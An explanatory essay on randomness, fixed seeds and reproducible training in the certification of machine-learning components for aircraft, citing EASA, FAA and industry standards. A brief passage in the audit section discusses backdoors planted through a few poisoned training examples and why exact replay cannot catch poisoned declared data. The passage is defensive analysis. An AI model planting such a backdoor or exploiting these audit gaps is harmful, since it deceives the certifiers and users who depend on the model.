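# Assuring randomised machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, and the role of fixed seeds in certification

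## Where randomness enters a learned component, and what certifiers mean by repeatable

In certification, a public authority checks that a product meets the safety rules for its kind before it enters service. For aircraft, the two most influential authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The evidence they accept for software has long included tests that another engineer can repeat with the same result. Machine-learning components, which take their behaviour from data instead of written rules, fit this practice badly because developing them involves chance, and in some designs so does running them. Engineers and regulators disagree about how much of this randomness a developer must hold fixed, how much it is enough to measure, and whether any may remain in service if the probability of failure stays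 below a stated bound.

### What certifiers ask of airborne software

Most airborne software is certified under DO-178C, a 2011 standard that the FAA and EASA both accept. A safety assessment gives each item of software an assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It falls under level D, near the bottom of the scale, because the pilot always makes the decision.

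The core of the standard is traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that, at level A, every system requirement must be traceable through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code and test cases, and every piece of code must be traceable back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works. The evidence consists of reviews, analyses, tests, traceability data and process records.

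Tests are therefore only part of the case. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) repeats the reason given in DO-178C, that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Tests still provide much of the evidence, but their use as evidence assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input. If it does, one run settles what the program does with that input, and an inspector who repeats the run a year later is checking the same fact. But if the program draws random numbers and mishandles a particular image one time in a hundred, it passes a single test on that image with probability 0.99, and a hundred independent repeats with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Each pass is then a sample, and the inspector needs statistics to interpret it. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls a system deterministic,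 in the usual engineering sense, if, "when given identical inputs, it produces identical outputs".

Neural networks fit this scheme poorly even without randomness. Developers don't write requirements for individual weights. Structural coverage, the usual measure of how much code the tests exercise, is also meaningless here, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and one test case can score 100%. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed how well existing aerospace standards fit machine learning and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, concluded that traditional methods are not enough on their own. EASA's response is learning assurance, the planned actions by which a developer shows that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. ED-324, a draft industry standard on the same lines, will at first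 cover only levels C and D. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European aviation standards body's working group that is helping to write it, gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

### A runway network, from photographs to weights

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that the Swiss company Daedalean built and flew in a joint project with the FAA. One neural network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image from a forward-facing camera on a small aircraft. A second network takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the runway and estimates six numbers that define the runway's geometry in the image, including the coordinates of its vanishing point. Conventional software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position relative to the runway and smooths the result over time. Mistakes early in this chain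 propagate and can compromise the whole landing guidance, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) observes of runway detection in general.

The second network is a long calculation with about 2.25 million adjustable numbers, most of them weights. A training algorithm sets their values by feeding labelled images through the network in small batches, measuring the error, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce it, many thousands of times.

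Randomness enters before training starts, when the developers divide the data. Daedalean had over 200,000 annotated photographs and over 30,000 synthetic images, and put about 85% of them into the training set. It checked the network on several validation sets, which were not used to adjust the weights. One was a random selection of the real photographs, including some near-duplicates of training pictures, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. Another contained only runways the developers had kept out of training. After 275 epochs (passes through the training data), the median error in placing the runway threshold was 1.6 pixels on the random selection and 17.3 pixels on the unseen runways. Repeating the random draw exactly would not close this gap, which comes from how the developers chose to sample.

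The weights then need starting values. Neurons that begin alike receive the same corrections and stay alike, so the software draws the weights at random, often from a bell curve centred on zero. Daedalean trained four copies of the network with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and all four run in the aircraft. The average of their outputs is the estimate, and differences between the outputs help to flag images unlike anything in the training data. The randomness is part of the safety design, because without it the four networks would be identical and their outputs would never differ.

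During training there are more draws. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the common ones:

- Shuffling puts the training images into a new random order, usually at each epoch. Every batch moves the weights a little, so a different order takes the network along a different path.
- Augmentation alters each image at random to stretch the data. Daedalean cropped, rotated, mirrored and changed the brightness of its pictures, and reached approximately 100 million training samples in this way.
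- Dropout switches off a random subset of neurons at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any few of them.

*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) adds to these sources the search for good settings, such as the size of the step taken at each correction. Developers sometimes try settings at random, and the resulting variation is not small compared with that from the other sources.

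### Seeds, generators and unplanned variation

The software makes these draws with a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence. Daedalean's engineers used "fixed and recorded seeds" so that they could reproduce a training run.

*Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) examines the Mersenne Twister, a widely used random number generator from 1998. Its full internal state consists of 624 integers and an index, about two kilobytes of data. An ordinary integer seed is too small to describe that state, so a seeding routine uses the seed to select a starting state. Software libraries may use different routines, so the same seed may lead to different starting states. Bertrand and colleagues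 therefore advise researchers to store the whole state.

All the randomness described so far is designed randomness, which somebody introduced on purpose and a seed controls. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* states that seeds give the same outcome "if everything else remains the same", but often something else changes. Graphics processors split a long sum among many parallel units, and the order in which the partial results arrive can vary from run to run. Since the computer rounds after each addition, a different order can change the last digits of the total. This unintended variation between runs that share a seed is called implementation nondeterminism. In one test reported in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, it changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. Seeds do not control this variation; an engineer can only switch it on or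 off, and only where the software allows it.

A difference of that size is usually harmless in a single calculation, but training can magnify it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment in which slightly changing one weight at the start of a short training run, with everything else kept the same, produced a network that disagreed with the unaltered one on 7.0 to 7.5% of predictions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs on an ordinary processor agreed on every prediction once the experimenters had removed the randomness from the training algorithm, but some disagreement remained on specialised hardware.

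### Two standards of repeatability

A certifier who asks whether a training process is repeatable can have either of two requirements in mind, and a process may meet one but not the other.

Exact reproducibility means that a rerun gives the same result bit for bit. Suppose a rule sends each of five photographs to the training set if the next random number is below 0.85, and to validation otherwise. Seeded with 42, the reference version of the Mersenne Twister gives 0.37454, 0.95071, 0.73199, 0.59866 and 0.15602, to five digits, so the second photograph goes to validation, and it does so again on any rerun with the same generator and seed. The same seed can give a different split in another implementation. Python's built-in random module uses the same algorithm, but after seeding with 42 it gives 0.63943, 0.02501, 0.27503, 0.22321 and 0.73647, and all five photographs go to the training set.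 For a whole training run to be exactly reproducible, every one of the millions of final weights has to match to the last binary digit.

Statistical repeatability means that reruns with different seeds give results that differ only within a stated tolerance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that, across 4,000 runs of an image classifier trained for 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points. If the tolerance is half a point either side of the average and the accuracies follow a bell curve, about 2 runs in 1,000 fall outside it, and most engineers would call the process repeatable. Networks trained for a single epoch had a standard deviation of 1.33 points. Roughly 70% of those runs would miss the same tolerance, although each could be exactly reproducible with a fixed seed and deterministic hardware.

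The tolerance has to be defined for a specific quantity. Two networks can have nearly equal accuracy but make mistakes on different images, so a process with repeatable average accuracy may still give different results for the same photograph of a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues say that their four networks generalise equally well but have different failure cases.

The two standards also answer different needs. Bertrand and colleagues imagine a researcher whose training runs mostly reach between 91% and 94% accuracy, except for one that reaches 74%. Only a spread of seeds brings the bad run to light. Only an exact rerun of it, with one source of chance altered at a time, lets the researcher find out whether the shuffle, the starting weights or the dropout was to blame. (Usage varies: Bertrand and colleagues call bit-for-bit agreement under identical conditions "repeatability", and keep "reproducibility"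 for independent researchers who obtain the same results.)

### What remains random in flight

Once training ends, developers normally freeze the model so that its parameters no longer change. Running it on new inputs is called inference. The FAA distinguishes this "learned" AI from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the FAA's first approvals to concern the frozen kind. Daedalean's networks are also frozen.

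An ordinary frozen network computes a fixed function. The starting weights, shuffles and augmentations shaped its parameters during training, and none of them happens again. Once engineers export the model from the training computers to the aircraft, dropout is normally off, so all the neurons stay on. The export may alter the function slightly, through lower numerical precision or different hardware, and developers have to check this, but the result is still a function. As long as the onboard arithmetic is repeatable, the same crop of the same runway image gives the same six numbers on every run.

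People nevertheless describe such networks as probabilistic or stochastic, and there are respectable reasons why. One lies in the output. The runway network returns, together with its six estimates, a measure of their uncertainty in the form of a normal distribution. Given the same crop, it returns the same distribution. Another reason lies in the guarantees. Balduzzi and colleagues give the typical form of a statement about performance on new data:

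P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

Here E_in is the network's average error on the training data, E_out is its expected error over all the inputs it may receive in operation, ε is the tolerated gap between them, and δ is a small probability that the statement fails. The probability P is taken over the random draw of the training data, so it is the chance that the developers collected a misleading set of photographs, not the chance that the network gives a different answer when shown the same photograph again. E_out is an average over inputs, so a network with a 1% error rate is wrong every time on a fixed set of images, which together make up 1% of the inputs expected in operation.

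Some components do draw random numbers in service. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout switched on, passes the same image through the network many times, and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a robustness guarantee from the vote, valid with a stated confidence. It is one route to certified robustness, the share of tested inputs for which the model's answer is proven to stay the same under any small change to the input. A stochastic policy, used in some learned controllers, assigns a probability to each possible action and draws one. Language models commonly generate text the same way, one word or word fragment at a time, so a fixed model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, as Zietsman notes. In all four cases the parameters are fixed, as they are in the runway network, but the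 output depends on both the input and the state of the random number generator, so a test that records only the input omits part of what determined the result.

### The dispute over "non-deterministic"

Published descriptions of AI in aviation do not always distinguish these cases. EUROCAE's working group aims to find sensible ways to certify AI systems, which it says have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that the outputs of machine-learning systems are "neither random nor unpredictable".

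By EASA's definition of determinism, the manufacturers' engineers are right about the runway network and about most systems now proposed for certification. EUROCAE's wording is too broad to apply to every AI system, though it suits a language model that samples its text and could pass as a loose description of training. EASA's concept paper uses a more careful phrase, the "stochastic origin" of machine-learning behaviour, which places the randomness in how the component was developed.

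Zietsman's argument shows how easily one sense can be mistaken for another. He quotes an earlier report by EASA and Daedalean that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". That is fair, because engineers arrive at the network's behaviour by fitting data, and no chain of reasoning leads from a written requirement to a particular weight. But he then says that a neural network trained on data does not satisfy the assumption that the same input gives the same output. This does not follow, because a network with no traceable design can still give the same output every time it receives the same input. Every neural network has trouble meeting DO-178C's expectation of traceability, but repeatable testing is a problem only if something random, designed or not, still affects the model when it runs.

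The other half of the manufacturers' claim, that the outputs are not unpredictable, is harder to accept as stated. For EASA, predictability is the extent to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state, and excessive complexity is one of the things that limit it. The network has 2.25 million parameters, so the practical way to find out what it will output for a new photograph is to run it. Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that the model will respond consistently to similar inputs. Determinism doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only identical inputs. The property they describe is what EASA calls stability of the model: for inputs x and x′ and small positive numbers δ and ε, if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε. A fixed function can violate this condition badly. EASA's glossary includes attacks in which someone finds a tiny alteration to an image that produces a large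 change in the output, and such an attack is more reliable against a deterministic network, because the altered image will produce the same wrong output every time.

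## The case for exact reproducibility from a fixed seed

Proponents of the strictest position want the developer to be able to train again from the archived data, code and seed and get the certified model bit for bit. An inspector can confirm that a frozen network gives the same answer every time without knowing how it got its weights. Conventional airborne software already meets a similar demand, because a conformity review under DO-178C checks that the developer can regenerate the executable code from the archived source code. A trained network has no source code that explains its weights. The nearest equivalent is the data, the training program and the random draws together, which is why proponents want the developer to archive all three.

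### Tracing a bad run to its cause

The most obvious use of an exact rerun is debugging. Bertrand and colleagues describe a hypothetical bad run that reaches 74% accuracy when most runs reach 91 to 94%. Researchers who can replay it first confirm that it gives 74% again. They then retrain with the same starting weights and dropout draws but the shuffle from a good run. If the accuracy recovers, the cause was the original shuffle, or at least its combination with those starting weights. If it doesn't, they restore the original shuffle and change the starting weights instead. These tests require a separate seed or generator state for each source of randomness, because with a single seed, changing the shuffle also changes the starting weights.

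How closely a rerun must match the original training run depends on the fault being investigated. In *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of image classifiers with identical seeds, without controlling the variation that graphics processors introduce. For their largest network, which sorts pictures into 100 classes, overall accuracy differed by up to 1.7 percentage points within a pair, and accuracy on a single class by up to 25 points. An approximate rerun would probably be enough to trace a 20-point collapse in overall accuracy, but not to find out why a network that performs well on average fails on one kind of runway. The second problem is more likely in certification, because nobody would submit a network whose overall accuracy had collapsed.

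*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in a language model that the company Gensyn trained with exactly repeatable arithmetic. About 2,000 steps into one run, the corrections to the first part of the network grew out of control while the rest trained normally. The engineers changed five suspected causes one at a time, including the data sampler and the learning rate, but the fault persisted. It disappeared when they replaced the layers that stored their weights at low precision.

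Exact reruns can also expose faulty hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, recommends deterministic training for debugging hardware as well as software. When two runs should match to the last bit, any mismatch points to a fault, but a chip that occasionally miscalculates is much harder to notice if runs never match.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

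Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has changed. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, a paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) write that developers can hardly adapt a model to new requirements or platforms without a reference version that behaves as agreed. They add that without reproducibility, nobody can be sure whether an improvement comes from a better method or from uncontrolled randomness.

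An exact rerun is ideal for checking changes that should not affect the result. If an engineer tidies the training code, for example, the old and new programs should produce identical weights. The engineer can check this by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes.

A fixed seed helps much less with changes that are meant to alter the model. If the developer adds 500 photographs of snow-covered runways, the same seed now shuffles a different list, and the new run diverges from the old one at the first affected batch. Training magnifies even tiny differences, as the experiment with one slightly altered weight showed, so the two networks will differ partly because of the new photographs and partly as networks trained with different seeds would. The fixed seed therefore makes the comparison look more controlled than it is. To find the effect of the photographs,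 the developer has to train each version several times with different seeds.

### Showing where the model came from

Configuration control is the practice of recording exactly which files and tools went into a product. DO-178C has sections on archiving and retrieval and on control of the development environment, as listed in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). EASA extends the idea to data. Under item DM-07-4 of its concept paper, applicants should trace every data set back to its sources, and "[e]ach operation should be shown to be reproducible." The item is part of data management, which runs from collecting and cleaning the data to splitting it into training, validation and test sets. A random split is one of these operations, and recording its seed is the obvious way to make it repeatable.

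DM-07-4 does not cover the weights. For training, EASA asks the applicant to identify the hardware and software and to state how the weights are initialised. A separate objective on the reproducibility of training could be read as a statistical requirement. EASA also says the concept paper is not yet definitive guidance.

Even when developers keep good records of how they trained a model, retraining it is useful because it tests whether those records are complete. Chen and colleagues found an example in Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, which programmers can load either directly or through the larger package TensorFlow. With recent versions of Keras, Chen and colleagues could reproduce a model exactly under either method, but the two methods gave different models. An accurate list of every library and its version number would not have shown this difference.

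### Audit and tampering

An auditor who retrains the model relies less on the developer's word. To allow such checks, Gensyn published its model's training data and code, a hash for every training step, and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor or graphics card and compare the result with the published hash. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from the "deterministic mode" of common training software, which reproduces a result only on the same machine in the same environment. That is enough for debugging, but an outside auditor seldom has the developer's machine.

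The model has 1.61 billion parameters, and no single ordinary machine can replay the whole training run, so the plan is for many auditors to share the steps. There are roughly 85,000 steps, since the run used 400 billion tokens (words or word fragments) at about 4.7 million per step. If auditors replay only a random 1% of the steps and someone has tampered with ten, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. An authority could reasonably repeat the whole training run for a runway network with only 2.25 million parameters.

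Donaghy and colleagues worry most about backdoors, hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. A few poisoned examples are enough to plant one, and they argue that earlier checks, which verify a training record only with some probability, could miss it. If an auditor accepts reruns that agree within a tolerance, an attacker can hide a small change within that tolerance, whereas if the auditor requires bit-for-bit agreement, a single undeclared image should change the hash. Exact replay does not detect poisoned images in the declared data, because the auditor's rerun reproduces the backdoor and the hashes match. The library that makes the arithmetic repeatable is also Gensyn's proprietary product, and any flaw in it would affect the audits that use it.

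### What engineers have achieved

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, began by interviewing 20 of the company's practitioners. These engineers knew that fixing seeds was the most effective way to control randomness in software, but they were reluctant to do it. They wanted randomness during testing because it exposes more problems, and they feared that a fixed seed would produce a worse model.

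The researchers therefore let each run draw its random numbers freely and recorded them. On Linux, the training software gets the random bytes for its generator from the operating system. The recording tool intercepts these requests, saves the bytes in a file of 13 to 38 kilobytes, and supplies the saved bytes instead of new ones on the second run. To address variation from the hardware, they listed the functions that add numbers in an uncontrolled order and replaced them with deterministic versions.

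The method was tested on six open-source image classifiers and a Huawei model that forecasts energy use. Without it, two training runs of one small digit-reading network disagreed on 48 of 2,500 test images. After it was applied, repeated runs of all six classifiers agreed on every prediction. The Huawei model was not reproducible at first, because the standard patch did not cover one of its functions, but an experimental patch fixed this. Training took 24 to 114% longer, almost entirely because of the deterministic functions. For the largest classifier, it rose from about 7 hours to about 15.

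Success in this study meant identical predictions and identical training losses at every epoch. The researchers did not compare the weights, so they did not prove bit-for-bit reproduction, though different weights would be unlikely to give the same losses throughout. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) makes this comparison, using hashes of the trained parameters from runs on the same hardware. Its method replaces one troublesome operation and adds about 1% to training time, whereas switching on the general deterministic setting adds 20 to 30%.

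The overhead of exact reproducibility varies widely for large models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its deterministic routines as minimal, while *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites a speed loss of up to 37.9% for one common step in training language models. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), fixing the order of arithmetic in inference reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes, mainly from results on inference, that exact reproducibility of large models is a solvable engineering problem. That seems right for developers who keep the same machines.

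Making results agree across different makes of hardware has much greater drawbacks. Gensyn's training ran about five times slower than optimised software on six machines, and nearly seven times slower on one. To limit the slowdown, its engineers used low-precision arithmetic, and the model ended with a higher prediction error than an ordinary version with the same design and data. They also had the resources to train on only about a tenth of the text used for a comparable open model. In a safety-critical component, giving up accuracy for exact replay would itself reduce safety.

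### Training software as a tool

Aviation rules contain an older argument for determinism. Before developers can rely on a software tool's output without checking it, they must qualify the tool by showing that it can be trusted. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning tools that give "the same output for the same input data" in the same environment. Training software meets this definition if its arithmetic is repeatable and the seed counts as part of the input, but not if it produces different weights on each run.

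The FAA later relaxed the rule for most tools. Its Order 8110.49, quoted in an FAA research report on software development tools, calls the strict reading too restrictive and allows a tool's output to vary as long as the applicant can show that every variation is correct. A diagram editor, for example, may store its entries in a sequence the user does not control. But the order keeps the strict reading for tools that affect the final executable image in the aircraft. A network's weights end up in that image, so by the same logic training software would have to meet the strict reading.

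Companies told the researchers that they did not know how to demonstrate determinism even for ordinary tools, and the report concluded that the requirement did not appear realistically testable. One vendor offered as evidence that its tool had handled over 6,000 models, which tested determinism only implicitly.

In 2011 a separate document, DO-330, replaced DO-178B's guidance on tools, and the FAA's *Advisory Circular 20-115C* (2013) recognised it together with DO-178C. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains that the rigour of qualification now depends on how an error in the tool could affect the software. There are five levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The user must also test the tool in its operating environment. A project under DO-178C must therefore make its case for training software in these terms, and cannot simply cite the 1992 sentence.

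Similarly, under EASA's item LM-03, the applicant should document the credit it seeks from the training environment and qualify the environment accordingly. A developer who asks the authority to accept that the training software did what its log records must therefore qualify that software, while one who relies entirely on tests of the finished network may have little to qualify. Compilers are a precedent for relying on tests. According to the FAA's report, developers do not qualify them, and gain confidence by keeping the generated code simple and testing it thoroughly. Supporters of exact reproduction can fairly reply that nobody can review 2.25 million weights as an engineer reviews simple code, so more of the assurance must come from the process.

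### Faithful copies of a faulty process

Exact reproduction shows where a model came from, but not whether it is safe. If annotators marked the runway edge wrongly in a thousand photographs, every rerun learns from the same errors. Likewise, the researchers with the 74% network can regenerate it as often as they like without improving it. Donaghy and colleagues accept that their audit does not remove biases from a model, but say that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. This claim is slightly too strong, because an auditor who has every training document still has to work out what the network learned from them.

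Exact reproducibility is also hard to maintain over time, because aircraft stay in service for decades and training software becomes obsolete much sooner. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich report that models written for one version of TensorFlow would not run with later ones, and that they could not keep two versions with graphics support on the same system. A developer who promises to regenerate a model in twenty years may have to store working computers along with the files.

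Supporters of exact reproduction reply that they never offered it as proof of safety. Regenerating an executable from its source code does not prove the program safe either, but reviewers ask for it because the other evidence is of little use if nobody can tell which program it describes. Supporters can also argue that a fault that repeats exactly is easier to find and fix, and that for a network that trains in hours, even doubling the training time adds little to a certification project. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich make a modest version of this case, calling reproducible training a necessary step towards quality guarantees.

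The case for exact reproducibility is convincing for debugging and for detecting undeclared changes, where an exact rerun gives information that is hard to get in any other way. The case for making it a condition of approval is weaker, because hashes of the data, code and final weights already establish much of a model's history, and a rerun mainly catches gaps in that record. If a developer cannot reproduce a thoroughly tested network, an authority would need a further reason to think the network is less safe before refusing it.

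## The case for certifying the frozen model, whatever produced it

Many engineers think a certification authority has no reason to require that training be repeatable. They see training as a search through the possible settings of the weights. Chance affects which network the search finds, but once the developer has chosen a network, frozen it and tested it, how it was found has no further effect on what it does. Similarly, someone looking for a factor of 8,051 by guessing at random might find either 83 or 97 first, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without repeating the guesses.

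Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace defended this view at a 2025 panel discussion (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Once engineers have verified and frozen a model, he said, it is "[s]ame input, same output every time". He added that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, and that a pilot doesn't care whether it uses a neural network or conventional software.

Pham (2025), an FAA specialist, gives the principle behind this in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*. He notes that a component's requirements come from the system around it, however the developer builds the component, and concludes that verifying those requirements should not depend on the development method either.

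The comparison with factors is limited because one multiplication proves that 83 divides 8,051, whereas tests of a network cover only a sample of the inputs it will receive. How safely an inspector can ignore a network's history therefore depends on how much the tests can establish.

### What the FAA wants to see

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft equipment to be adequate for frozen models. Those rules require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level, but they don't prescribe how to build the equipment.

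The difficulty is that engineers can trace the flight code back to the network's definition, but cannot trace that definition to the system's requirements. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft. It concedes that failure analysis is hard when engineers may be unable to identify a network's anomalous behaviour in advance.

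This approach puts the FAA somewhat at odds with ED-324, the draft industry standard, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the agency's concern that the draft stresses development processes more than evaluation of the deployed artefact, meaning the trained model as installed. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to address:

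- Precision is how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data.
- Behaviour is what the model outputs, both for inputs within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for) and for inputs outside it.
- Expected error is a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence is a quantitative assessment of how good the model's calculated output is.
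- Sensitivity is the change in the output when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness means that the modelling data cover the whole domain of valid inputs.

Applicants would have to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. For the runway network, a precision requirement might limit the error in pixels on labelled photographs. A sensitivity requirement might limit how far the estimated runway edge moves when the picture darkens slightly.

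An inspector could assess the first five characteristics in a network of unknown origin, given suitable test data, but data completeness concerns the data that the developer used to build the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that these data define the intended behaviour, so they partly serve as a written specification. Even an assessment against the FAA's list therefore depends partly on how the model was produced, though the list contains nothing about seeds or repeatable training.

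Supporters of process evidence also have a good statistical argument. A network's failure rate depends only on its weights and the inputs it receives, but the way it was produced can affect how much an inspector should trust a clean test result. Suppose a flawed network fails on one input in 1,000 and a sound one never fails. A careless process produces flawed networks half the time, and a careful process one time in 100. A flawed network passes 1,000 independent tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If a network passes them all, the probability that it is flawed is about 27% if it came from the careless process and about 0.4% if it came from the careful one.

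After 10,000 clean tests, the probability is below 0.01% in both cases. The training process matters most when there are too few tests to settle the question, as is usually true when the acceptable failure rate is very low. This is a reason to ask how a developer trained a network, but not necessarily to demand an exact rerun.

### The cruise-altitude network

The FAA is developing its position through individual projects. A company with a novel design can agree with the FAA on an issue paper, which records how the company will show compliance. The best-known machine-learning example is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the small level D network that suggests an altitude to the pilot.

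Collins used the network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. According to Evans, Ford said that the goal was to test the certification path and that the function was not a new capability. Collins worked with the FAA for over a year.

Collins began with a white paper, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. It covered the network's architecture, intended use and operating conditions. It also described the training data, how Collins had collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including the tools and the choice of parameters. Test results in the paper showed that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard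 orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements just because the network was a small part of a larger piece of software.

In this account, Collins had to describe its training process, but Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no requirement to repeat it or to train further networks for comparison. The case is therefore a real precedent for approval based mainly on the finished model. (One of the three, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.)

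It is also an unusually easy case. An older algorithm already calculates the best altitude, so engineers could in principle check the network's output against the right answer for as many inputs as they liked. No such algorithm exists for photographs of runways, where people have to supply or check the labels. The pilot can also reject a poor altitude recommendation. The case therefore gives little guidance on how much testing would justify using a network whose errors the crew might not notice in time.

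### ED-324 and its delays

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, formed in 2019, is writing ED-324. According to the two organisations' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, the first issue covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but only if the model stops learning before it enters service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. Developers may not use the first issue above level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that guidance for levels A and B has not yet been agreed.

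The draft arranges development as a W made of two Vs, as EASA's guidance does. In the first V, developers specify the component, manage the data, and train and verify the model. In the second, they turn the model into software or hardware and verify it again. The second V covers what the aircraft will carry, so the FAA's objection is about the balance between the two Vs.

The committee's language favours the frozen-model view on one point. The committee states in its presentation that "[o]nce deployed, an ML model is software", and that the model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It treats the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as subject to random failure, but not the model.

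This is right about determinism, but "correct" needs careful reading. A sorting program is correct if it sorts every list. A network that locates runways doesn't meet that standard if it misplaces the runway in 1% of photographs, yet it might meet its requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE themselves equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. So a correct model must be one that meets its thresholds and that the flight code reproduces faithfully. Engineers can check the code much as they check other software, but they have to estimate the model's performance from samples.

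The standard, ED-324, is late. An older version of EUROCAE's working group page gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. It was still dealing with about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, and EUROCAE had just opened a public consultation. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025 still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The newer version of the working group page lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Its supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, along with a separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

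The delay is awkward for EASA, which wants the standard in time to support its rulemaking under the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA was moving towards requirements for particular domains. Later that month, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policy on aircraft certification. For now, applicants have to work from EASA's concept paper and individual agreements with the authorities.

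### From a trained model to flight code

Anyone who certifies the frozen model has to be sure that the aircraft runs the same model that the developer tested. Training usually takes place on powerful computers with software unsuited to avionics, so engineers must rebuild the network for a smaller onboard machine. EASA divides this work into several objectives:

1. After verifying the trained model, the applicant captures a full description of it (LM-15).
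2. The applicant writes requirements for the implementation, including memory, worst-case execution time, and how closely the onboard outputs must match those of the trained model (IMP-01).
3. The applicant validates both the description and these requirements (IMP-02).
4. If the work gives rise to further requirements, the applicant passes them to the engineers responsible for the system and its safety assessment (IMP-03).
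5. The applicant identifies every transformation of the model after training, along with the tools involved, and validates its effect on behaviour and performance (IMP-04).
6. The applicant develops the result under the normal assurance processes for airborne software and hardware (IMP-05).

Freezing is one of the transformations in the fifth step. During training, the software stores the weights as variables, along with the gradients it uses to correct them. Engineers freeze the model by turning the weights into constants and deleting the gradients and anything else used only in training. They may then convert the file to another format and optimise the calculation, for example by using simpler arithmetic. EASA allows an optimisation at this stage only if the outputs stay within the tolerance. The applicant has to return any optimisation that changes the model's behaviour or performance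 to the learning stage for verification.

Further objectives cover the rebuilt model. The applicant verifies that no transformation has harmed the properties it is meant to preserve (IMP-06), assesses differences between the training and onboard platforms (IMP-07), and measures performance again on the test data (IMP-08). IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the onboard computer.

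Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the static model. But EASA lists reproducibility among the principles of configuration management, and expects applicants to control data sets and tools as configuration items. It has not adopted the strong form of the frozen-model view, which holds that how the weights were produced is irrelevant.

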